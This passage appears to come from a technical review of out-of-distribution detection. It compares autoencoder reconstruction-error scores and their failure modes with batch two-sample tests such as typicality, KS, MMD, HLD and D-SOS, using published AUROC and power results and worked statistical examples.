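The network's errors were concentrated on particular digits. It rebuilt 8 badly but rebuilt 1 well, and An and Cho's detectors had also missed 1. Yamaç and colleagues explain this with the geometry of data that come in several groups. If one group lies along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical axis, a linear model that rebuilds (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also rebuild their sum, (1, 1), which belongs to neither group. A nonlinear network can avoid this, but the reconstruction loss doesn't penalize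 it for rebuilding (1, 1). In their account, the strokes of a 1 lie in the space that 4, 5 and 7 span together. If the code is too small, the model instead drops what is specific to each group and raises false alarms on normal data.

### Copying and simple images

In *Bayesian Autoencoders*, Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020) suspected that their networks failed to distinguish SVHN from CIFAR-10 because they had learned to copy their inputs. A Bayesian autoencoder uses a distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, and one approximation they used was an ensemble of five separately trained networks. As with WAIC, the hope was that these networks would disagree about unfamiliar images. But with squared error, the AUROC was 0.038 for a single autoencoder and 0.039 for the ensemble. The rebuilt SVHN house numbers closely resembled the originals, and neither sparsity nor regularisation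 solved the problem.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. A network that copied every image perfectly would have zero error on all of them, giving an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.038 means the network rebuilt house numbers much better than the photographs it was trained on. House numbers are simple images, which makes them easy to compress and also gives them high likelihoods under density models.

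An autoencoder can rebuild inputs it should flag even if it hasn't learned to copy every input. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10. It detected uniform noise perfectly, so it had not learned to copy everything. But its AUROC for images of a single colour was 0.006, which means it almost always rebuilt them with less error than CIFAR-10 images.

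*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) found that a VAE trained on faces rebuilt low-contrast images systematically better than high-contrast ones. Yamaç and colleagues found that their VAE rebuilt blurred images better than sharp ones. The strongest blur reduced its squared error to about a ninth of the value on sharp images, and its average AUROC over seven blur settings was 0.133. Their plain autoencoder came much closer to copying its inputs, with a typical error of a fraction of one grey level on both sharp and blurred images. Its AUROC over 16 kinds of degradation was 0.504.

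### Does a small enough code prevent copying?

According to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), You and colleagues had shown that the common network types all tend towards copying when trained to reconstruct. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, object that this ignores the size of the code. They consider a network in which one linear layer compresses D features to a code of d numbers and another expands it again. To copy the features, the two weight matrices must satisfy

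W₁W₂ = I

Setting W₁W₂ equal to the identity matrix gives D² equations with 2Dd unknown weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution if d is less than D/2. Comparing ranks gives a stronger result. W₁W₂ has rank at most d and the identity matrix has rank D, so no code with d < D can exactly copy all possible features.

But a detector can fail without copying everything. It only has to rebuild the OOD inputs it receives. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that networks with small codes still rebuild some abnormal regions, and they recommend shrinking the code until it holds no more information than normal images require. They tested this on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans. The table gives the AUROC for several code sizes:

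| Numbers in the code | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

The code size matters a great deal, but the best size for X-rays is a poor choice for the Brain Tumor scans. Cai and colleagues found the best sizes from results on test data that included abnormal scans. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, confirms that existing approaches still depend on test results to choose the size. A user who has no examples of OOD data can't choose it this way.

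Shrinking the code doesn't always help an autoencoder flag unusual inputs. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN, each described by eight measurements. The autoencoder was meant to detect jets that contain dark matter particles. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 with a code of six numbers, and the results were similar with two to five. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell as the network got better at rebuilding everything.

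Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, challenge the assumption that an autoencoder needs a bottleneck to avoid learning to copy its input. They added skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the code, and the networks still did not learn to copy. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their best network with skip connections reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.696 for the best one with a bottleneck. But on FashionMNIST against MNIST, skip connections lowered the AUROC of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.986 to 0.912.

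They also tested codes larger than the input, but those results are weaker evidence about bottlenecks. In the image networks, a layer of 100 units came just before the code, so without skip connections all the information still had to pass through 100 numbers. An ordinary autoencoder with a small code reached 0.686 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN here, while a similar one had reached 0.038 two years earlier. The layers and code sizes differed, and neither paper isolates the cause. A small code prevents perfect copying, but it doesn't guarantee good detection and isn't always needed for it.

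### Anomalies in the training data

All of these experiments used clean training data. If the training data contain anomalies, rebuilding them also lowers the training loss. Suppose 99 points vary along the diagonal with a variance of 1, and one faulty reading lies 20 units from their centre, perpendicular to the diagonal. That reading alone produces a variance of about 4 in the perpendicular direction. PCA with one component therefore keeps that direction, so it rebuilds the faulty reading exactly and the ordinary points with an average squared error of about 1.

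Neural networks are more flexible, but *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) likewise warns that after training on contaminated data, individual loss values may not separate anomalies from normal inputs. None of the changes to the score or the network discussed below is designed for this problem, so the user has to clean the data.

### The Bernoulli bias

Sometimes the network rebuilds an image badly and the score hides it. Many autoencoders for images use the Bernoulli log-likelihood, also known as binary cross-entropy, in place of squared error. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and its rebuilt value x̂, it is

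x · log x̂ + (1 − x) · log(1 − x̂)

A perfectly rebuilt black pixel scores 0, but a perfectly rebuilt grey pixel with x = 0.5 scores −0.69. If the decoder rebuilds a black pixel as 0.1, the score is −0.11, which is still better than the grey pixel's score. Images with many black pixels therefore look normal even when the reconstruction is poor.

MNIST digits have large black backgrounds. For an ensemble trained on FashionMNIST, Yong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the score and the share of black pixels. A single autoencoder with a Bernoulli likelihood detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.230. Training it with a Gaussian likelihood, which is equivalent to squared error, raised the AUROC to 0.978. This change requires no extra work, but it only removes the Bernoulli bias. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.601 with the Bernoulli likelihood and 0.038 with the Gaussian.

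Chauhan and colleagues argue that a Gaussian is the wrong model for pixel values, which have a fixed range. They score each image by its likelihood minus the likelihood that a perfect reconstruction of it would get. To counter the advantage of low-contrast images, they also stretch the contrast of every image so that its darkest pixels become black and its brightest white. Together, these steps gave an AUROC of 1 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. The method needs only one pass through the network and is 50 to 100 times faster than likelihood regret. However, stretching removes real differences in contrast, so the detector could no longer detect that a camera produces faded images.

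### Scoring the code as well as the error

The point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is far from the codes of the training data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore add a second term to the score:

score(x) = α · D_M(f(x)) + β · ℓ(x)

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error, f(x) is the code, and D_M is the code's Mahalanobis distance from the average training code. Each weight, α and β, is the reciprocal of its term's standard deviation on held-out in-distribution data. D_M does for a nonlinear autoencoder what T² does for PCA. It requires storing only a mean and a covariance matrix, and it adds little computation.

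Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one MNIST digit and used the other nine as OOD data. At the code size that worked best for plain reconstruction error, the new score raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3 and from 0.778 to 0.836 for 8, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5. The new score also made the choice of code size less critical, within limits. For the digit 2, it raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937 with a code of 64 numbers, but lowered it slightly, from 0.691 to 0.662, with a code of 512.

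The distance treats the training codes as a single cluster. If they form two, the average lies between them, and the blind spot that Bouman and Heskes found between 0 and 1 might get one of the lowest distances. A Gaussian mixture on the codes can represent separate clusters and assign a low density to the gap. Zong and colleagues introduced such a model, DAGMM, in 2018 after noticing that some anomalies had ordinary reconstruction errors.

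A mixture model requires the user to choose the number of clusters, and it has performed poorly in later comparisons. When Yoon and colleagues left out one MNIST digit at a time, the mixture model DAGMM had an average AUROC of 0.423, compared with 0.677 for a plain autoencoder. Neither a distance nor a mixture can detect an anomaly whose code lies among the normal ones. For example, Yamaç and colleagues found that the code of an 8 lay close to those of 5. Only the large reconstruction error showed that the 8 was an anomaly, so a detector that scores the code must also score the error.

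### Memory modules

The network in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) has a memory module that stores a set of typical codes during training. For each new input, it finds the few stored codes most similar to the input's own code and passes a combination of them to the decoder. This addresses both copying and the reconstruction of inputs far outside the training data, because the decoder never receives the input's own code. Combining codes from two classes might still produce an output between them.

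Adding a memory module makes an autoencoder less accurate on normal data. Bouman and Heskes call this loss severe and add that the module makes training much more complex. Yoon and colleagues warn that new in-distribution inputs can get large errors because the memory limits how well the model generalises. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, with 16 numbers in the code, the module raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.696 on the RSNA X-rays but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on the BraTS2021 scans.

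### Raising the error away from the data

Yoon and colleagues' *normalized autoencoder* changes the training itself. It turns the reconstruction error ℓ into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant called the temperature, and Ω is the integral that makes the total probability one. The density is high where the error is low. A model that rebuilt every point on an infinite diagonal perfectly would have an infinite Ω, so it could not be a valid density.

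Training an autoencoder by maximum likelihood lowers the reconstruction error on the training data and raises it on samples drawn from the model. If the network can rebuild something not in the data, the sampler should eventually produce it, and the next training step raises its error. In principle, this corrects low errors beyond the data, between clusters and on simple images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.175 to 0.920 for SVHN and from 0.006 to 0.963 for single-colour images. With one MNIST digit left out of training, the average AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUROC for the digit 1 rose from 0.131 to 0.919.

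Sampling takes the most computation, because every training step needs new samples from a Markov chain, which moves through the input space in many small random steps. For images, the network also had to be trained as an ordinary autoencoder first. Yoon and colleagues start each chain from a decoded image with a low error. When they used two standard starting methods instead, the averages on MNIST were only 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than without the correction. They also chose their settings using an extra OOD dataset that was not used in the test.

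When the CMS Collaboration applied this training to its jets, the errors on both the training data and the network's samples grew without limit. A modified loss stopped this, but after a while the network again began to rebuild jets it should have flagged, and this could not be seen from the loss. The collaboration then trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance between its samples and the training data. This distance measures how far one set of points has to move to match the other.

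This version was stable, and detection was best when the distance was smallest, so the users knew when to stop training without examples of the signal. It worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, further evidence that a small code is not essential. Training can take up to ten times as long as for the original normalized autoencoder, but scoring a new jet takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder.

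Yamaç and colleagues avoid sampling by corrupting training images. Their loss rewards output close to the clean original and penalizes output close to the corrupted version, which discourages the network from copying its input. On MNIST, this loss alone raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. The AUROC reached 0.929 when they also masked parts of the input, encouraged sparse codes and trained a second autoencoder on the first one's codes.

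The gains were larger for degraded photographs. Across the 16 kinds of degradation, the new loss raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929, although the training had not included rain or underwater images. It also made the squared error on clean photographs about 90 times as large, though still small. The theoretical guarantee covers only the kinds of corruption used in training, so the autoencoder can still rebuild inputs it should flag if those corruptions do not cover them.

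## How do the detectors compare with sample-based tests on the same data?

Much of the difference between input-level detectors and batch tests comes from how they use a score, whichever model produces it. Suppose the scores of in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a new camera raises every input's score by 0.2. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random unshifted one, is then only Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.56, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A threshold that flags 5 percent of in-distribution inputs would flag 7.4 percent of the shifted ones. Someone checking the flagged inputs one by one would hardly notice this increase.

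A batch test can average the scores, and the average of n inputs has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. If the user knows the in-distribution mean, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has 90 percent power when

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.2)² ≈ 214

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the 95th and 90th percentiles of the standard normal distribution. The score therefore detects the shift reliably in a batch of about 214 inputs, even though it is almost useless for a single input.

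If instead 99 percent of the inputs stay the same and the other 1 percent score 6 higher, the mean rises by only 0.06. The outliers also increase the standard deviation to 1.16, so a test on the mean needs about 2,700 inputs for the same power. A threshold at 3 flags 99.9 percent of the outliers and only 0.13 percent of the ordinary inputs. Among 2,700 inputs, it would flag practically all 27 outliers and three or four ordinary inputs, and the user would know which ones to look at. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that batch tests lost much of their power when only 10 percent of the images changed.

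A better statistic partly offsets this disadvantage. A batch test that raises an alarm whenever at least three inputs score above 3 reaches 90 percent power with about 470 inputs, at a false positive rate below 3 percent. The choice of statistic also mattered in simulations reported in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026). When two distributions differed near the centre, the KS test had a power of 0.449 at a sample size of 1,000, compared with 0.193 for the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails. When the distributions differed in the tails, the Anderson–Darling test had the higher power at every sample size.

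Both calculations assume that the shift raises the scores. With real density models, the shift may lower them or leave them unchanged, so the comparison also depends on the model.

### Typicality and kernel tests in 2019

Nalisnick and colleagues published an early comparison in their June 2019 paper on typicality. They trained a Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST and tested batches of 2, 10 and 25 images. The OOD images came from MNIST and from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. All tests had a target false positive rate of 1 percent.

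The typicality test compares the average log-likelihood of the batch with that of the training data, and the study's KS test compares their full distributions of log-likelihoods. The study also included two kernel tests, MMD and the kernelized Stein discrepancy. But its MMD test was not purely sample-based, because the kernel came from the trained model. This *Fisher kernel* treats two inputs as similar if the model's log-likelihood has similar gradients for both, so a poor model could weaken the MMD test as well.

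The table gives the share of OOD batches that each test detected with 10 images:

| Model, OOD data | Typicality | KS on likelihoods | MMD | Stein discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Glow, NotMNIST | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| PixelCNN, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| PixelCNN, NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| VAE, MNIST | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
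| VAE, NotMNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On MNIST, the likelihood tests were far better than the kernel tests with all three models. MNIST digits have higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST images, so the average of ten log-likelihoods already shows a clear difference. A kernel test is sensitive to many kinds of difference and needs more images to detect this one. With 25 images, MMD also reached 1.00 for Glow, but only 0.59 for the PixelCNN.

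The ranking reverses with the PixelCNN and NotMNIST. Even with 25 images per batch, the typicality test detected only 1 percent of batches, while MMD detected all of them and the Stein discrepancy detected 99 percent.

The actual false positive rates varied around the target. Most were 6 percent or lower, but the rate for the Stein discrepancy reached 11 percent with the VAE and batches of 10. Small differences in power therefore mean little, but this variation is far too small to explain the large differences in the table.

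### When more inputs do not help

The typicality test failed on NotMNIST because the PixelCNN gave NotMNIST and FashionMNIST almost the same distribution of likelihoods. If two datasets have exactly the same distribution of likelihoods, any test that uses only the likelihoods flags OOD batches at its false positive rate, whatever the batch size.

Suppose the data consist of two independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution, so the density depends only on a point's distance from the origin. If a software fault removes the minus sign from every negative value of the first measurement, all distances stay the same, and so do the likelihoods. A detector that uses only the likelihoods would miss the fault even after a million inputs, but a test on the measurements themselves could detect it in a batch of ten, because without the fault the chance of ten positive values in a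 row is 1 in 1,024.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar overlap for a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images had an average log-likelihood closer to the training average than the held-out CelebA images did. No threshold on the typicality statistic could reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images and still accept the CelebA images. The overlap was smaller for the PixelCNN and the VAE, so the problem depends on the model as well as the datasets.

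A batch test that checks for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, such as the typicality test, can detect OOD data that a plain likelihood threshold misses. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a plain threshold accepts nearly all SVHN images, but the typicality test flagged 42 percent of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

More similar datasets were harder to tell apart. For a Glow trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 in batches of 25, the typicality test had a power of 0.74 and the KS test 0.89. The KS test can detect changes in the spread of the likelihoods as well as in their mean. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the typicality test flagged only about 20 percent of batches, even with 150 images per batch.

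Nalisnick and colleagues report no MMD results for these colour photographs because they found that the kernel tests required too much computation for decisions in a running system. Once the likelihoods are available, the typicality test only has to add them up, whereas both kernel tests compare pairs of images.

### A distance built from many likelihoods

One way to keep more information than a single likelihood is to compute many of them. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with probabilistic circuits. Each node of a circuit describes some of the variables and has its own likelihood for an input. Collecting the likelihoods of selected nodes gives a vector L(x). For a batch of T inputs, the *hierarchical likelihood distance* (HLD) is

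HLD = ‖ (1/T) · Σₜ L(xₜ) − E[L(x)] ‖

E[L(x)] is the average vector under the circuit's own distribution, and the circuit's structure makes it possible to compute it exactly.

Suppose one node models a variable that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The node's likelihood is 0.8 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0, so its expected value is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If only half of the values in a batch are 1, the average likelihood is 0.5, and the distance is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. But if the node modeled a fair coin, the likelihood would be 0.5 for both values, and the distance would stay at zero even if the coin became biased. Bhumika K and colleagues call the distance a pseudo-metric because it can be zero for two different distributions. Using many nodes makes such a failure less likely.

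The threshold also comes directly from the circuit. If C is the covariance matrix of L(x), the threshold at the 5 percent level is approximately

τ = √( tr(C)/T + (1.645/T) · √(2 tr(C²)) )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula treats the squared distance as normally distributed, which is not quite right. For the single node above, it would give a false positive rate of about 6.8 percent in large batches. On synthetic data drawn from circuits for five tabular datasets, HLD's actual rate was between 5.9 and 6.7 percent.

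Bhumika K and colleagues compared HLD with other batch tests on the same five datasets. They trained a circuit on one class and used another class of the same dataset as OOD data, with 500 trials for each pair of classes. The table gives their results, from August 2026, at a target false positive rate of 5 percent:

| Test | Power, 10 inputs | Power, 100 inputs | False positives, 100 inputs | False positives, 1,000 inputs |
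|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLD | 0.716 | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| MMD | 0.681 | 0.979 | 0.166 | 0.807 |
| Typicality | 0.352 | 0.608 | 0.091 | 0.753 |
| Average likelihood | 0.276 | 0.542 | 0.070 | 0.446 |

The false positive rates were measured on real in-distribution data held out from training. HLD and MMD had far more power than the two tests that use one likelihood per input. On Connect-4, a dataset of board-game positions, the average-likelihood test detected only about a third of OOD batches even with 1,000 inputs per batch, while HLD and MMD detected all of them.

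HLD can also show roughly where the shift is, because its square is a sum of one term per node. When the circuit had learned the digit 0 and the batch contained 8s, the largest terms came from nodes covering the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 does not.

### What the false alarms measure

MMD's false positive rate was 0.807 because its reference sample came from the circuit instead of real data. Bhumika K and colleagues drew the sample this way because they assumed that no in-distribution data would be available after training. The test therefore compared real data with synthetic data and detected that the circuit was an imperfect model. With a real reference sample, both samples would come from the same distribution, and a permutation test would keep the false positive rate at 5 percent for any batch size.

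The typicality and likelihood tests also drew their references from the circuit. The original typicality test sets its threshold with held-out data, which would have avoided most of these false alarms too.

Larger batches make the problem worse because the model's error stays the same while the random error shrinks. Suppose the model's average score is too low by 0.05 standard deviations. On in-distribution data, a one-sided test for high scores at the 5 percent level will then reject about 13 percent of batches of 100, 47 percent of batches of 1,000, and practically all batches of 10,000.

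HLD has the same weakness when the circuit fits the data badly. Bhumika K and colleagues also trained circuits on single MNIST digits. With batches of 1,000 images, HLD's false positive rate was 0.178 on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, it was 0.823, compared with 0.995 for MMD, 0.921 for typicality and 0.888 for the average likelihood. Digits sampled from the full-size circuits looked fragmented and noisy. HLD already detected 99.6 percent of OOD batches when each contained 10 images, so larger batches mostly added false alarms.

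The study also understates how well MMD can perform, because the reference sample was only as large as the batch. When a test compares two averages, 10 new inputs and 10 reference inputs give about the same precision as 5 new inputs and a very large reference sample. A user with thousands of stored inputs to use as a reference would therefore get better results from MMD at the same batch size.

HLD's small lead at 10 inputs is uncertain for another reason. In a separate experiment on the choice of nodes, the combination used for the main results had an average power of only 0.369 at 10 inputs. The two sets of results differ widely on Sensorless, a dataset of motor measurements, with 0.978 in one and 0.122 in the other. Sensorless supplies 10 of the 21 pairs of classes, so it strongly affects the main average. On Connect-4, MMD was better than HLD with 50 inputs (0.665 against 0.516) and with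 100 (0.961 against 0.857).

On the small MNIST images, the ranking changed with the batch size. With one image, typicality had a power of 0.624, the likelihood 0.498 and HLD 0.419. With ten images, HLD had the highest power (0.997), followed by MMD (0.962), typicality (0.944) and the likelihood (0.905). MMD had a power of 0.193 with one image, but this can't be compared fairly with the other results because its reference sample also contained only one image.

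Some sample-based tests are stronger than plain MMD. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes one in which software selects and trains a model to tell the two samples apart. It outperformed MMDAgg and a deep-kernel MMD test on the kinds of image shift that Rabanser and colleagues had simulated, except with very small samples. The comparisons with density models used simpler versions of MMD, so they probably understate how well sample-based tests can perform.

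### Group tests in a flow's latent space

A normalizing flow can also serve as a feature extractor for a two-sample test. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, map a batch of images to noise vectors and project them onto 50 to 200 random directions. They score the batch by averaging the KS statistics for each direction.

Projecting the data onto random directions can reveal changes that don't appear in any single coordinate. In the earlier example, brightness and contrast each had a variance of 1, and the correlation between them was 0.8. Each measurement looks like standard normal noise on its own, but the variance along the diagonal through (1, −1) is only 0.2, so a projection close to this direction reveals the correlation.

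The KS statistic needs something to compare the projections with. If the flow is perfect, in-distribution images become standard normal noise, and the test needs no reference sample. Since real flows are imperfect, Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that compares the new noise vectors with those of the training images. The table gives the AUROC with Glow and batches of 10, which here is the chance that a random OOD batch gets a higher score than a random in-distribution batch:

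| Training data, OOD data | Compared with normal noise | Compared with training images | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

An AUROC near zero means that OOD images produced noise closer to the normal distribution than in-distribution images did. Comparing with the training images fixes this, because the result no longer depends on the flow producing normal noise. Both versions use the same flow, projections and statistic, so the improvement must come from the reference sample.

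The version with a reference sample was not the best on every pair. For CIFAR-10 against LSUN, it scored 0.58, while typicality scored 0.94. None of the methods did much better than guessing on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues chose the length of training to suit the version with a reference sample, and for Glow on CIFAR-10 they stopped after only two passes through the data. The other methods might have done better with a different length of training.

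Jiang and colleagues applied the same two-sample test to raw pixels to find out whether the flow helps. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC for batches of 10 was 0.62 on pixels and 0.99 on Glow's noise vectors. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it was 0.90 on pixels and 0.99 on the noise vectors. But FashionMNIST against MNIST reached 1.00 even on pixels, and for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, pixels gave 0.96 while a RealNVP flow gave 0.93. An invertible network cannot add information about the difference between two distributions, so it can only make that difference easier for KS tests on projections to detect.

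A small simulation by Jiang and colleagues shows how much grouping alone can improve detection. In-distribution data came from a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, and OOD data from one with a correlation of −0.5. The likelihoods of single points gave an AUROC of only 0.57, while the group test reached 0.77 with batches of 20 and 0.97 with batches of 100.

However, averaging the exact log-likelihoods would do even better here. An OOD point's log-likelihood is on average 0.67 nats lower than an in-distribution point's, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.90 for batches of 20. Pooling the inputs therefore explains the improvement in this example, and the KS statistic adds nothing, though it becomes useful when the likelihoods of the two datasets overlap more closely.

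Jiang and colleagues also adapted the method to single images by creating a batch of 40 rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of each one. With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.82 for SVHN but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.57 for CelebA, compared with the plain likelihood. The 40 versions are not independent, so they provide less evidence than a real batch.

### Turning any outlier score into a two-sample test

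A test that uses a reference sample can be run on scores from any model. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) introduces D-SOS, a test that takes outlier scores for a reference sample and a new batch. The scores may come from a density model, an autoencoder, or a classifier's uncertainty or prediction errors.

D-SOS compares the share of inputs in each sample that score above a threshold, called the contamination rate, and does this for every threshold. If 5 percent of the reference inputs and 12 percent of the new ones exceed a high threshold, the new batch contains more outliers. The test statistic is an AUROC weighted toward high thresholds, so differences among ordinary inputs count less. Shuffling the scores between the two samples gives a p-value.

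Most two-sample tests have the null hypothesis that the distributions are equal, whereas the null hypothesis of D-SOS is that the new batch is not substantively worse than the reference sample. This should prevent many alarms over harmless shifts, provided that high scores mean worse data.

According to R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the reference scores must come from data held out from training. Otherwise even a new in-distribution batch would look worse than the reference data, making the test invalid.

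Kamulete uses measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species to show how the choice of score affects the result. After a harmless random division into training and test flowers, a score from a domain classifier gave a p-value of about 0.004, while scores based on density, prediction error and uncertainty raised no alarm. In another division, the test flowers came from the densest part of the data. The density score again raised no alarm, but the prediction errors and the uncertainty indicated a problem, because two of the species overlap in this region, which makes even very typical flowers hard to classify.

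Because its null hypothesis is one-sided, D-SOS can miss a shift when OOD inputs get better scores than in-distribution ones. If it used reconstruction errors from the CIFAR-10 autoencoder that had an AUROC of 0.038 on SVHN, it would not flag a batch of SVHN house numbers, since their errors are mostly lower than those of CIFAR-10 images.

A two-sided KS test on the same errors should detect the batch easily. If the errors followed two normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.038 would mean their averages were 2.5 standard deviations apart. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions would be about 0.8, which a KS test can usually detect with ten inputs.

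*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) makes two further objections to D-SOS. The first is that an outlier score is only a substitute for what the user cares about, such as a drop in accuracy. The second is that D-SOS tests on a single occasion, such as the end of a year, and cannot monitor continuously. The paper's own method tracks the model's errors directly and can raise an alarm at any time, but it needs correct labels.

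### Harmful shifts without unusual inputs, and harmless shifts with alarms

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) studied shifts in which no single image is unusual. They used 130,486 retinal photographs to simulate clinics whose patients mostly belong to one subgroup. Their classifier for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.79 depending on patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could cause harm. They consider outlier detectors unsuitable here because each new image resembles part of the original data, although they did not test any.

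Batch tests did detect many of these shifts. When all the new patients also had other eye diseases, a domain classifier trained on 1,000 images detected the shift in 85 percent of batches of 30 and in all batches of 100. A deep-kernel MMD test detected it in 40 percent of batches of 100. When the shift was towards lower-quality images, the classifier detected it in 81 percent of batches of 100, and the MMD test in 15 percent.

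A change in the proportion of men and women was much harder to detect. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to reach a power of 0.79 with batches of 500. People cannot see a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina, and the change had little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

A batch test can also be too sensitive, as Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed in October 2026. Their two chest X-ray classifiers reduce each image to 1,024 features, and a final linear layer W turns the features h into outputs. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

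W(h + δ) = Wh

and the outputs stay the same. Badea and colleagues made six such changes. An MMD test on the main components of the features detected all six, while one on the five outputs of interest detected none.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The test on the features raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the test on the outputs in 52 percent. A density model fitted to the features would probably react to harmless changes too, since it also scores features that the final layer ignores.

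### Reconstruction error in batch tests

Few published studies compare reconstruction error with sample-based tests on the same data. The experiments on typicality, HLD and latent-space tests all used likelihoods or noise vectors. Jiang and colleagues tried an autoencoder, but they used its codes in place of random projections. The random projections did better than the codes with the same number of dimensions.

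*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, includes reconstruction error among its detectors and warns against treating it as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. A batch test can use reconstruction error without such calibration because it only compares the errors in the new batch with those in a reference sample.

In the example with brightness and contrast, PCA with one component has an average squared error of 0.2 on in-distribution images. If the correlation between the two measurements falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the average error rises to 0.3. Scoring single images by their error then gives an AUROC of only 0.56, but a test on the average error has 90 percent power with about 100 images.

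If brightness and contrast instead both rise by 0.5 in every image, the images move along the diagonal that PCA keeps. The reconstruction errors do not change, so they cannot be used to detect the shift at any batch size. A test on the average brightness would need only about 35 images. An autoencoder's errors also miss any shift among inputs that it reconstructs equally well. Running a two-sample test on the codes, which the encoder has already computed, can reduce this problem.

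### The methods side by side

The table compares input-level scores, batch tests on those scores, and two-sample tests on the inputs or their features. The batch sizes are approximate because they depend on the shift and on the quality of the model or features.

| | Input-level score | Batch test on the scores | Two-sample test on inputs or features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | One input | 2 to 25 for large shifts, hundreds for small ones | 10 to 100 for large shifts, hundreds or thousands for small ones |
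| Stored data | The model and a threshold | The model, with held-out scores or a threshold for each batch size | A reference sample, often with a feature extractor |
| Rare outliers | Flags each one if its score is extreme | Weak when using the average, better when counting extreme scores | Usually weak |
| Small shifts in every input | Almost no detection | Good if the shift changes the distribution of scores | Good if the shift changes the chosen features |
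| Effect of model error | Can rank OOD inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones | Can hide a shift; causes false alarms if the reference comes from the model | No extra false alarms with a real reference sample, but poor features reduce power |
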